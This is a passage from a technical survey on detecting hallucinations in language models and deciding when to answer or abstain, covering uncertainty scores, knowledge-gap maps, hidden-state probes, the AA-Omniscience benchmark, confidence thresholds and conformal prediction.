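The main tests used three sets of reasoning questions: CSQA (commonsense), GSM8K (school mathematics) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). Liu and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B.

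| Score | Samples | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fDBD, most likely rivals | 1 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| NCI | 1 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 3 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 3 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

On Qwen 2.5 7B, fDBD beat the best earlier method by four points on CSQA and AQuA but by one on GSM8K. Its lead was also smaller on trivia, where an answer may be only a few tokens long.

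Liu and colleagues argue that repeated sampling suits reasoning poorly because correct solutions can follow different paths. They gave the sampling methods only three samples, though raising SelfCheckGPT to ten on AQuA barely helped. They did not test the simplest remedy, which is to compare only the final answers, as Müller and colleagues did. Ou and colleagues found that sampling methods improved more than single-answer methods when models wrote out their reasoning. So fDBD looks like a good low-compute option, but the evidence doesn't show that it beats a well-designed sampling method.

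### Errors that the model repeats

If a model learned a common misconception in training, it may give the same wrong answer in every sample. Semantic entropy is then zero, so a detector that relies on it accepts the answer. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with such errors or with systematic mistakes in reasoning.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, derive a limit on how common this can be when every question has one right answer. Let L be the model's average loss, −ln p(right answer), over all questions. Suppose that on a share s of the questions it puts a probability of at least γ on one meaning. Each time that meaning is wrong, the loss is at least −ln(1 − γ), so a low average loss leaves room for only a few such errors:

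share of confident answers that are right ≥ 1 − L / (s × −ln(1 − γ))

With L = 0.3, s = 0.7 and γ = 0.95, at least 86% of the confident answers are right. If the loss L is 1.0 instead, the guaranteed minimum falls to 52%. Agreement between samples is therefore reassuring only where the model is already known to do well, and a loss measured on familiar questions may not hold for a new subject.

Single-answer scores might catch some repeated errors, because a model can write the same words with more or less certainty. Liu and colleagues tested their score, NCI, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. NCI had an AUROC of 0.68 and perplexity 0.64, so both help somewhat but are far from reliable. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) describes a variant called semantic energy, which uses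 raw logits instead of group probabilities, so ten identical wrong answers don't necessarily score zero.

Another option is to compare different models, which may not share the same misconceptions. On trivia, Tomov and colleagues found that disagreement among three instruction-tuned models from different developers was a better signal (0.87) than any single model's semantic entropy (0.73 to 0.84). This comparison still fails when all three models have learned the same error.

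### Questions with several right answers

Samples can also differ because the question allows more than one answer. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, point out that a single confidence score combines uncertainty from gaps in the model's knowledge, ambiguous input, and the range of acceptable outputs. For example, a question about which medication to take for type 2 diabetes has several answers, while a question about which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack has only one, insulin.

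Tomov and colleagues built two test sets of such questions, with 468 and 2,553 items. For each question they estimated a "true" distribution over the right answers by counting how often English Wikipedia states each one. Asked for one essential component of the fire triangle, for instance, a model should say heat 35% of the time, fuel 36% and oxygen 29%. They then defined epistemic uncertainty as the mismatch between this distribution p* and the model's own distribution p:

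epistemic uncertainty = Σ_y p*(y) log₂ (p*(y) / p(y))

If a model's ten answers to that question split 4-3-3 among heat, fuel and oxygen, the mismatch is 0.01 bits. If they split 8-1-1, it is 0.69 bits. The ranking reverses under semantic entropy, which is 1.57 bits for the first split and 0.92 bits for the second.

The experiments used base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often each method ranked two questions correctly by epistemic uncertainty. Random guessing would score 0.5. The ranges are across the six models.

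| Method | Trivia, one right answer | Smaller ambiguous set | Larger ambiguous set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Iterative prompting checks whether putting earlier answers in the prompt changes the next one. It was designed for ambiguous questions but did no better. The performance of small networks that take the models' hidden states as input also dropped, to between 0.56 and 0.64. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores indicated the opposite of what they should have.

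No score computed only from a model's distribution over answers can show whether that distribution is right. Suppose ten samples split 4-3-3 among three answers. The split is perfect if the answers should have those shares, but badly wrong if only one of the less frequent answers is correct. Any such score would be the same in both cases.

However, Tomov and colleagues' target is stricter than most users need. A model that always answers "heat" is never wrong, even though it has a large mismatch with Wikipedia. Their near-random results therefore don't show that the methods are equally bad at catching wrong answers. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested error detection more directly by accepting any listed right answer, and still found that uncertainty tracked errors strongly on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. They also cite Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that entropy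 and agreement still worked when questions had several answers. Tomov and colleagues note that this test asked the model to list all valid answers at once, which is a different task.

One remedy is to estimate ambiguity separately. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, and sent each question to the matching predictor. Adding ambiguity information improved some scores by more than 10 points on a scale where 0 means rejecting answers at random and 100 means rejecting all the wrong ones first. It helped even on TriviaQA, where about 16% of the questions turned out to be ambiguous.

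Recognising ambiguity is difficult. With Llama 3.1 8B, scores computed from the model's answers identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of only about 0.54 on one dataset, while methods using its hidden states reached 0.71 to 0.73. The system can resolve some ambiguity by asking what the user meant. For example, "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" could refer to dyslexia or an anagram. Asking doesn't help with the fire triangle question, which is clear but has three right answers.

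### Cost and access

The methods differ greatly in how much extra text the model has to generate and in what the user must be able to see.

| Method | Extra generation | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | None | Token probabilities |
| fDBD, NCI | None; 2–3% more time per token | Internal features and last-layer weights |
| Self-judgment | One short reply | Token probabilities |
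| Semantic entropy, standard | About ten answers | Text and token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy by counting; Deg; EigV | About ten answers | Text only |
| SelfCheckGPT | Several full answers | Text only |
| Semantic entropy for long texts | Several short answers per claim | Text only |

The sampling methods also need a second program to compare the answers' meanings, unless the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters. Generating the samples usually takes more computation than comparing them. The reasoning models in Müller and colleagues' study generated about 4,200 tokens per response to expert-level science questions, so ten samples would take about 42,000 tokens. Running the samples in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation.

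Only the standard version of semantic entropy requires access to a model's internals, although Ou and colleagues list the method among those that need it. Farquhar and colleagues developed the counting version because GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time. An outside user of a closed model can run any of the text-only methods by asking the same question in separate conversations, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. The user can't run fDBD or NCI, but the company that operates the model could, with very little extra computation.

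## Mapping the gaps in a language model's knowledge

A model's sampled answers can agree on a misconception, or differ because a question has several right answers, so agreement doesn't reliably show whether the model learned the fact. If it didn't, more samples or longer reasoning won't produce the fact, and the system has to abstain or look it up.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) gave early evidence that models can partly tell which questions they can answer. Researchers have since mapped the gaps in models' knowledge directly by asking them very large numbers of questions with known answers.

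### A map of 791,060 facts

In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) made what they believe is the largest map of knowledge gaps to cover several models. They took 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. Developers routinely train models on Wikipedia, but most of these facts are obscure, so a model may have seen each one only a few times. For each fact, a language model that was not being tested wrote one question in Arabic and one in English.

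The researchers tested five open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 12B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and gpt-oss-120B. (The numbers give each model's size in billions of parameters.) Each model answered every question eight times, and the share of right answers decided the label:

- Known: at least 75% right, or six to eight answers out of eight.
- Weak: at least 25% but less than 75%, or two to five answers.
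- Unknown: less than 25%, or at most one answer.

For every model, most facts were unknown, from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama in Arabic. Popularity made little difference, as at least 58% of facts were unknown for every model even among the tenth with the most page views. Larger models had a higher share of known facts, but large gaps remained. In Arabic, 12.9% of facts were known for Gemma 4 31B, about twice the share for Gemma 4 12B, but 83% were still unknown.

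These figures are probably somewhat too high. The grading program searched the model's reply for an accepted answer, and checks using other language models put its error rate at 5% to 13%. Most of those errors were right answers marked wrong.

Eight wrong answers also don't prove that a fact is missing. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each try will miss eight times in a row 43% of the time. But the "unknown" label was stable. When Aijaz and colleagues took eight new samples from Gemma 4 12B for about 5,000 facts, 98.9% of the unknown facts were unknown again, while 59.6% of the weak facts stayed weak.

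### Do different models miss the same facts?

Comparing several models can expose an error that one model repeats, but it can't supply a fact that none of them has learned. Aijaz and colleagues measured how often two models lack the same facts by dividing the number of facts unknown to both by the number unknown to at least one. Between models from different developers, this overlap was 0.75 to 0.91, while the same measure for known facts was only 0.16 to 0.61.

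The title overstates the contrast, because large sets overlap more by chance. Suppose two models each know 200 of 1,000 facts, do not know the other 800, and share 110 known facts. The same 110 shared facts give an overlap of 110/290 = 0.38 for known facts and 710/890 = 0.80 for unknown ones. If the models had learned their facts independently, the overlaps would be about 0.11 and 0.67, so the known facts overlap much more than chance predicts and the unknown facts only slightly more. Aijaz and colleagues report this pattern in their data, where the known overlap was 5 to 12 times the chance level and the unknown overlap 1.1 to 1.6 times.

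The raw overlap still lets engineers use a list of one model's unknown facts as a first guess for another model before testing it. Between 76% and 99% of the facts on such a list were also unknown to the second model, which was 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming every fact was unknown.

### When one sample is enough

The experiments took about 9,950 GPU-hours, so Aijaz and colleagues tested whether fewer samples would be enough. When a model's first answer was wrong, the fact was unknown 91% to 97% of the time. Separating known facts from weak ones took four or more samples. It therefore takes less computation to ask about every fact once and collect more samples only for the facts the model gets right. For Gemma 4 12B, this cut the estimated running time from 39 hours to 7 on an eight-GPU machine.

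The 91% to 97% figure is high partly because unknown facts are so common in this collection that flagging every fact as unknown would be right 71% to 88% of the time. Gaps are probably rarer on everyday questions, so a larger share of the warnings there would be false alarms.

Checking a single sample also requires an answer key. The method is good for mapping in advance which facts a model gets right, but it doesn't work for new questions from users.

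### Reading a gap from the hidden state

A probe can assess a new question without an answer key. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, the token's hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes this list as input. Aijaz and colleagues used the hidden state *h* at the last token before the model starts its answer, and computed

score = w · h + b

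The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on labeled facts. A high score suggests that the model knows the answer, and the model doesn't have to generate any tokens to compute the score.

The researchers fitted a separate probe to every layer of three models, using 5,000 facts for each model. Half of these facts were known and half unknown, with equal numbers in Arabic and English. They tested the probes on facts not used in the fitting.

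| Model | Best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 32 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 33 of 48 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 of 60 | 0.89 |

The probes are unlikely to be relying on something superficial, such as questions about obscure facts tending to be longer. Question length alone had an AUROC of at most 0.58, and popularity alone at most 0.60. Probes did no better than guessing when the researchers shuffled the labels or used the model's input before its first layer. When the researchers matched known and unknown questions by length, most of the signal remained for Gemma 4 31B, with an AUROC of 0.83.

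However, the test was easier than real use. It left out all weak facts and any unknown facts that the model had gotten right once in eight tries, so the probe only had to separate clear cases. It also used equal numbers of known and unknown facts, all from one subject area. Aijaz and colleagues did not fit probes to Qwen3.6 or gpt-oss. Because a probe requires the model's hidden states, outside users can't apply one to a closed model.

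The cases between the extremes are harder. In An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, a plot of hidden states shows known and unknown questions overlapping heavily near the probe's boundary. Some questions in this zone have misleading labels, for example because the model made a lucky guess. An and colleagues measured how far each question was from the boundary:

distance = |w · h + b| / ‖w‖

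With *w* = (3, 4) and *b* = 0, a hidden state of (3, 4) is 5 units from the boundary, while (1, −0.5) is 0.2 units away. The researchers kept the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary. They then trained two small models to answer the ones on the known side and reply "I don't know" to those on the other side.

Filtering the training questions improved results a little. An and colleagues combined performance on answering and abstaining into one score out of 100. On trivia questions like those used in training, Llama 3 8B scored 77 with filtering, 74 without it, and 49 when the researchers only told it to abstain if unsure. On SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions not used in training, it scored 31 with filtering and 25 without it. Both SimpleQA scores are low mainly because the trained models did poorly on questions that the original model could answer.

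### Why a model may answer anyway

A probe's success means that the hidden state contains information about the gap. The model may still give a wrong answer, because this information may not affect what it writes. How often a model answers "I don't know" can also depend on the language. In Arabic, Llama 3.1 8B did so at least once in eight tries for 51.5% of the facts it did not know, compared with 5.0% in English. For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 5.5% and 0.1%.

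Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the cause inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions that nobody could answer from the information available, such as a reading-comprehension question about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Before the model wrote anything, they compared the logits of its possible first tokens:

margin = highest logit among tokens that begin an answer − highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention

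A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and a negative one predicts that it will abstain, for example with "Unsure". The sign matched the model's response in 97.6% of cases. Margins tended to be lower for unanswerable questions and distinguished them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81, but 27% of unanswerable questions still had a positive margin.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward layer, the two kinds of component that make up these models. A gate at 1 leaves the component's output unchanged, and a gate at 0 removes it. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing all gates towards 1 in one run and towards 0 in another. They classified a component as promoting answers if its gate stayed open despite the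 push to close it, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed despite the push to open it.

Only about 5% of components in a typical model promoted either answering or abstention. Those that promoted answering were more concentrated in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstention tended to come later and were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering that had already built up.

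The researchers then multiplied the output of the answer-promoting components by ten, which almost eliminated needless abstentions. When they multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components by as much as 1,000, the models still answered many unanswerable questions. The two labels are a simplification, though. Removing the answer-promoting components made the models answer more often, because the margin no longer separated answerable from unanswerable questions well.

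Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the signals from these components to decide whether the model should answer. It raised the accuracy of that decision from 69% to 81%. The share of answerable questions on which the model needlessly abstained fell from 32% to 13%. Judging from the paper's averages, the share of unanswerable questions that would still get an answer fell only from about 30% to 25%. Most of the gain therefore came from answering more answerable questions, not from preventing unsupported answers.

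The study covers only unanswerable questions. It does not cover questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, such as who ran the village post office in 1911. The same mechanism may also cause wrong answers to those questions, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Models that reason in writing sometimes note that a question lacks necessary information and then answer it anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. Some of the test questions were mathematics problems with a necessary condition missing. Others came from four parts of the benchmark AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), one of which covers medical diagnosis. The paper also cites earlier evidence from AbstentionBench that intensive training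 in reasoning can make models worse at abstaining.

A second language model read each response and judged whether the reasoning recognised that something was missing. The table shows how often this happened, how often the model abstained, and the second number divided by the first.

| Model | Method | Noticed | Abstained | Abstained, of those noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
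| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | None | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | Prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% |

The prompt told the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information. Judge-Then-Solve is a training method that makes this check compulsory. The model must state whether the question is answerable before it starts solving, and if it judges the question unanswerable, it must stop and abstain. Gu and colleagues first trained the models on 1,091 examples in this format, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for following the format, acting in line with the stated judgment, and answering or abstaining correctly.

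After this training, the models almost always acted on the problems they noticed, so the remaining failures came from not noticing. Qwen3 still missed the problem in 27% of the questions. Training was barely better than the prompt at making Qwen3 notice missing information, although it helped DeepSeek a great deal.

The training also made the models worse at questions that gave enough information to answer. The share of right answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3, partly because the models now abstained on some of these questions. With the prompt alone, the shares were 89.1% for DeepSeek and 94.0% for Qwen3. A team that can't retrain its model can therefore get much of the benefit from a prompt.

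### AA-Omniscience: a public test of gaps and guesses

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public benchmark that tests both a model's knowledge and whether it abstains when it lacks an answer. The paper comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The questions have short, exact answers, such as the name of a court case or the version of a program that introduced a feature. The model has no search tools and is instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model marks each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

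The two main measures are:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The net score ranges from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right, and is the share of those on which it made a wrong claim.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5, set to reason at length, had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. Scores then rose quickly, with GPT-6 Astra reaching 44 on the original question set, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The company has since replaced that set of 6,000 questions with version 1.1, which has 3,000. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the new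 version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of the model's answers were wrong. It did not answer 21% of the questions correctly, which makes its hallucination rate about 12/21, or 57%. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.) Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 share the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 4%.

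The model with the most knowledge thus guesses wrongly on 57% of the questions that it can't answer correctly. Even so, if none of its answers were partly right, it attempted about 91% of all the questions and got only about 13% of those wrong. The 13% matters more to a user who sees only the model's answers, while the 57% matters more to an engineer who wants the model to say when it needs to look something up.

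A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it knows little and abstains often. If a model gets 5% of questions right and 1% wrong, and abstains on the rest, its hallucination rate is about 1%, but its net score is only 4. This may be why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the new leaderboard.

The net score has a similar weakness at the low end. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Each wrong answer also cancels one right answer, which won't suit every use.

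Results differ between subjects. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, while Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Newer models have replaced all of these leaders, but the differences are a reason to test a model on the subject it will be used for. Jackson and colleagues warn against using their 600 public questions for this, because there are too few on each subject. Their questions are also all in English and draw heavily on sources from English-speaking countries, so a good score is weak evidence that a model knows facts like those in the Arabic collection.

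### Searching for gaps automatically

A fixed set of questions can only find gaps in the subjects it covers. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, built a program that chooses its next question in response to the model's earlier answers. One language model writes the questions and another, the target, answers them. The program then computes the entropy of the target's token probabilities, which is high when many different words seem plausible. It learns by reinforcement which questions to ask, with the reward

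reward = |entropy of the previous answer − entropy of the current answer|

Entropy should change sharply at the edge of the target's knowledge. Wang and Lu treated an answer with entropy of 40 or less as within the target's knowledge and one with 170 or more as beyond it. About 80% of more than 2,000 answers fell into one of these two groups.

Their examples expose a serious problem with this rule. It counted "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?", with an entropy of 27, as within the model's knowledge and "Are there limits to human creativity?", with an entropy of 211, as beyond it. But the second question has no single right answer, so no fact is missing. Its answer is probably also longer, which tends to raise the entropy. Values near 200 must be totals over many tokens, because the entropy of one token can't exceed about 17 bits even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

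Low entropy is not a reliable sign of knowledge either, because a model can assign high probability to a misconception. Wang and Lu also tested the search on only three small, old models. Their main comparison with randomly chosen questions measured how quickly the search reached low-entropy answers, not how many real gaps it found.

Artificial Analysis and Aijaz et al. also generated their questions automatically, but from documents that contain the answers. This lets them check whether the model is right, so their method is a better basis for finding gaps. An automated search could also use such documents and focus most of its questions on subjects where the model has already failed.

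### What search and retrieval change

Many deployed systems can search the web or a company's documents, so their answers can include facts the model doesn't know. Aijaz and colleagues estimated how much searching could help by using their existing samples to simulate several systems. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 12B on the Arabic questions.

| Simulated system | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
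|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 8.5% | 90.3% | 1.1% |
| Reasons before answering | 11.9% | 87.8% | 0.3% |
| Answers only if a first sample was right | 6.9% | 1.6% | 91.5% |
| Same, but looks up the other facts | 87.3% | 1.6% | 11.1% |

The last two rows show best-case results because both systems check a first sample against the answer key, which no real system has for a new question. For the last row, the researchers also assumed that the search always returns the exact sentence from which they took the fact, and that the model answers correctly whenever that sentence is sufficient. They did not test this with a real search engine.

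Raising the effort setting of gpt-oss-120B from low to high made its reasoning about 20 times as long, but increased its share of known Arabic facts by only 4.6 percentage points. Gemma 4 12B and gpt-oss-120B also produced about twice as much reasoning for unknown facts as for known ones. A system that detected questions about unknown facts early would save computation by searching for the answers instead of reasoning at length.

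A model that can search still needs stored knowledge. Jackson and colleagues point out that it has to understand a question's context and acronyms to search for the right thing. It also has to recognise when to search, and a model that is confidently wrong may never do that. They suggest that a model with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate could suit tasks that rely on search. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for example, got only 16% of their original questions right, but its hallucination rate was 26%.

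The documents a system finds when it searches may not contain the answer. Two of the three question sets in Nguyen and colleagues' study test this. One pairs questions with passages that don't answer them, and the other removes a document needed to combine several facts. On the first of these sets, Llama 3.2 3B's margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.64. A model like this could easily give an answer that the document doesn't support.

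## Turning a warning into a decision to answer, abstain or refer

A model can write an answer even when it lacks the fact it needs or has found only irrelevant documents. A diagnostic can estimate how likely that answer is to be wrong, but whether to give it also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A 70% chance of being right may be good enough for a film recommendation but not for a drug dose.

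### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining scores zero. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p)c = (1 + c)p − c

This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). If c is 4, the system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 80%. The threshold is 50% if c is 1 and 99% if c is 99.

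Artificial Analysis' net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. This sets c at 1, so a model scores best by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses a penalty of t/(1 − t), which gives the same rule but starts from the threshold t and calculates the loss from it.

Abstaining often has a downside too, because someone else has to deal with the question. If abstaining loses r points, the threshold falls to (c − r)/(1 + c). With c = 4 and r = 0.5, the system should answer when its probability of being correct is above 70%.

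*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that such a rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of success accurately. Suppose c is 4 and a model gives 90% confidence on questions that it gets right 60% of the time. Under the rule, it should answer, for an apparent gain of 5 × 0.9 − 4 = 0.5 points per question. Its real average is 5 × 0.6 − 4 = −1, so it would do better to abstain every time. When the penalty for a mistake is very large, even slight overconfidence is harmful. If c is 99, a model that gives 99.5% confidence but is right 97% of the time loses two points per answer on average.

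Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, measured this loss on ten models released by the end of 2025. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, which they varied from 0.1 to 100 points. The rule's threshold rises from 9% to 99% over that range, but the models abstained about equally often at every penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, all ten scored below zero, the score for always abstaining.

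The researchers then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer counted. Every model's score improved, but none rose above zero. Gemini 3 Flash, whose stated confidence averaged 89%, went from −0.52 to −0.17 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. GPT-5 nano, whose confidence averaged 51%, went from −0.69 to just under zero.

### Why the threshold works better outside the model

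A model may abstain often because of how the prompt is worded, not because a mistake would be serious. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the two effects in 12 versions of small open models. With a stated confidence threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt included the probability that a proposed answer was right.

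Larger models respond somewhat more. Moon cites a test of four frontier models that abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, given no threshold, usually answered unless its confidence fell below about 39%. By the rule above, that cutoff would suit a task in which the penalty for a mistake is only 0.63 times the reward for a right answer. When the prompt did state a threshold, the model's confidence had too little effect on whether it answered.

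A simple program outside the model can compare confidence with the threshold instead. This makes the decisions consistent, in that a higher threshold never leads to more answers. Moon found that such a program clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50% when the confidence was calibrated on the test questions themselves. With calibration on TriviaQA and testing on PopQA, the program did worse than the line at a threshold of 75%. The quality of the decisions therefore still depends on calibration that fits the new questions.

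Training might eventually make the outside program unnecessary. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for training models to adapt to any threshold stated in the prompt, and notes that an earlier attempt failed to make behaviour vary with the threshold. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four thresholds. It answered less as the threshold rose, but its decisions still departed too often from the rule it was trained on.

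### Coverage and error rate

A stricter threshold lowers coverage, the share of inputs that the system handles itself, but it usually also lowers the error rate on those inputs. A risk-coverage curve shows this tradeoff. To draw one, engineers take labeled examples and sort the system's answers from most to least confident. They accept only the top answer, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, each time plotting coverage on the horizontal axis and risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, on the vertical axis.

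Suppose a system gives ten answers. In order of confidence, the first four are right, the fifth is wrong, the next three are right, and the last two are wrong. The table shows five points on the curve, along with the total score at two values of c.

| Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 3 | 0 |
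| 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 6 | 3 |
| 90% | 2 | 22% | 5 | −1 |
| 100% | 3 | 30% | 4 | −5 |

A team that can tolerate a 15% error rate would choose the highest coverage that keeps errors below 15%, which is 80%. That coverage is also best if c is 1. If c is 4, the team should stop at 40%, because three of the next four answers gain one point each and the other loses four.

If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be roughly flat at 30%. With a perfect ranking, it would stay at zero up to 70% coverage and then climb to 30%. Wang and colleagues plot the same information as accuracy against the share of answers rejected, and compare models by the area under that curve. The area also depends on how many questions a model gets right overall, and it doesn't determine where a team should set the threshold.

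The left end of the curve is unreliable because it is calculated from few answers. A system that is wrong 20% of the time gets four answers in a row right 41% of the time. Engineers therefore need many examples, and should measure the error rate on examples they didn't use to choose the threshold.

### When failures are rare

Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs and fails on 2% of them. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity catches 18 of the 20 failures, but it also flags 98 of the 980 inputs that the system handles correctly. Only 18 of its 116 warnings, about one in six, are justified.

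The detector may still be worth using. A person who reviews the 116 flagged inputs finds 18 failures, but would find only about two in 116 inputs chosen at random. The failure rate among the 884 unflagged inputs is about 0.2%, compared with 2% across all inputs.

When failures are this rare, improving specificity raises the share of justified warnings much more than improving sensitivity does. Perfect sensitivity with the same specificity would bring that share to 17%, while 90% sensitivity with 99% specificity would bring it to 65%.

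### Conformal prediction

Engineers usually choose a threshold by looking at past results. Conformal prediction is a way to choose one that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The system outputs a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and the set contains the right answer at a rate the engineers choose, such as 80%. (Papers call this rate "coverage", but it has nothing to do with the share of inputs that a system handles itself.)

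The method works with any classifier and needs only a calibration set, which consists of labeled examples that were not in the training data. Here is how it works for a classifier of cats, dogs and foxes, with nine calibration photographs and a target of 80%:

1. For each photograph, take the probability that the classifier gives to the right label and subtract it from 1. If a photograph shows a cat and the classifier gives "cat" 70%, the score is 0.30.
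2. Sort the nine scores. Suppose they are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.90.
3. Multiply the number of photographs plus one by the target, rounding up if necessary. This gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.55.
4. For a new photograph, include every label whose score would be 0.55 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 45%.

If the classifier gives a new photograph 93% for "cat", the set contains only "cat", and the system can answer. If it gives 50% for "cat" and 46% for "dog", the set contains both, and the system might refer the photograph to a person. If it gives three labels 40%, 35% and 25%, the set is empty, which is also a reason to refer the photograph.

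The guarantee holds because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the nine others, its score for the right label is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions when all ten scores are sorted. In eight of those positions the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the right label with a probability of at least 80%. This is true even if the classifier is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, though a poor classifier produces larger sets.

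The standard guarantee in conformal prediction holds only on average over inputs, although *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a guarantee for each output. Suppose 90% of photographs are clear and their prediction sets contain the right label 85% of the time, while for the blurry 10% the figure is 35%. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 80%, which meets an 80% guarantee even though the sets for most blurry photographs miss the right label.

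The average also covers the photographs that the system refers. Suppose that, out of 100 photographs, the system answers 60 with a single label and refers the other 40 with two possible labels. The single label is right for 42 of the 60, and the pair includes the right label for 38 of the 40. The sets therefore include the right label for 80 of the 100 photographs, but only 70% of the system's answers are right. A team that wants a guarantee about those answers needs a method designed to provide one.

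The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With nine photographs, the rate for the engineers' threshold can easily be 12 points above or below 80%. With 999, it typically deviates by about one point.

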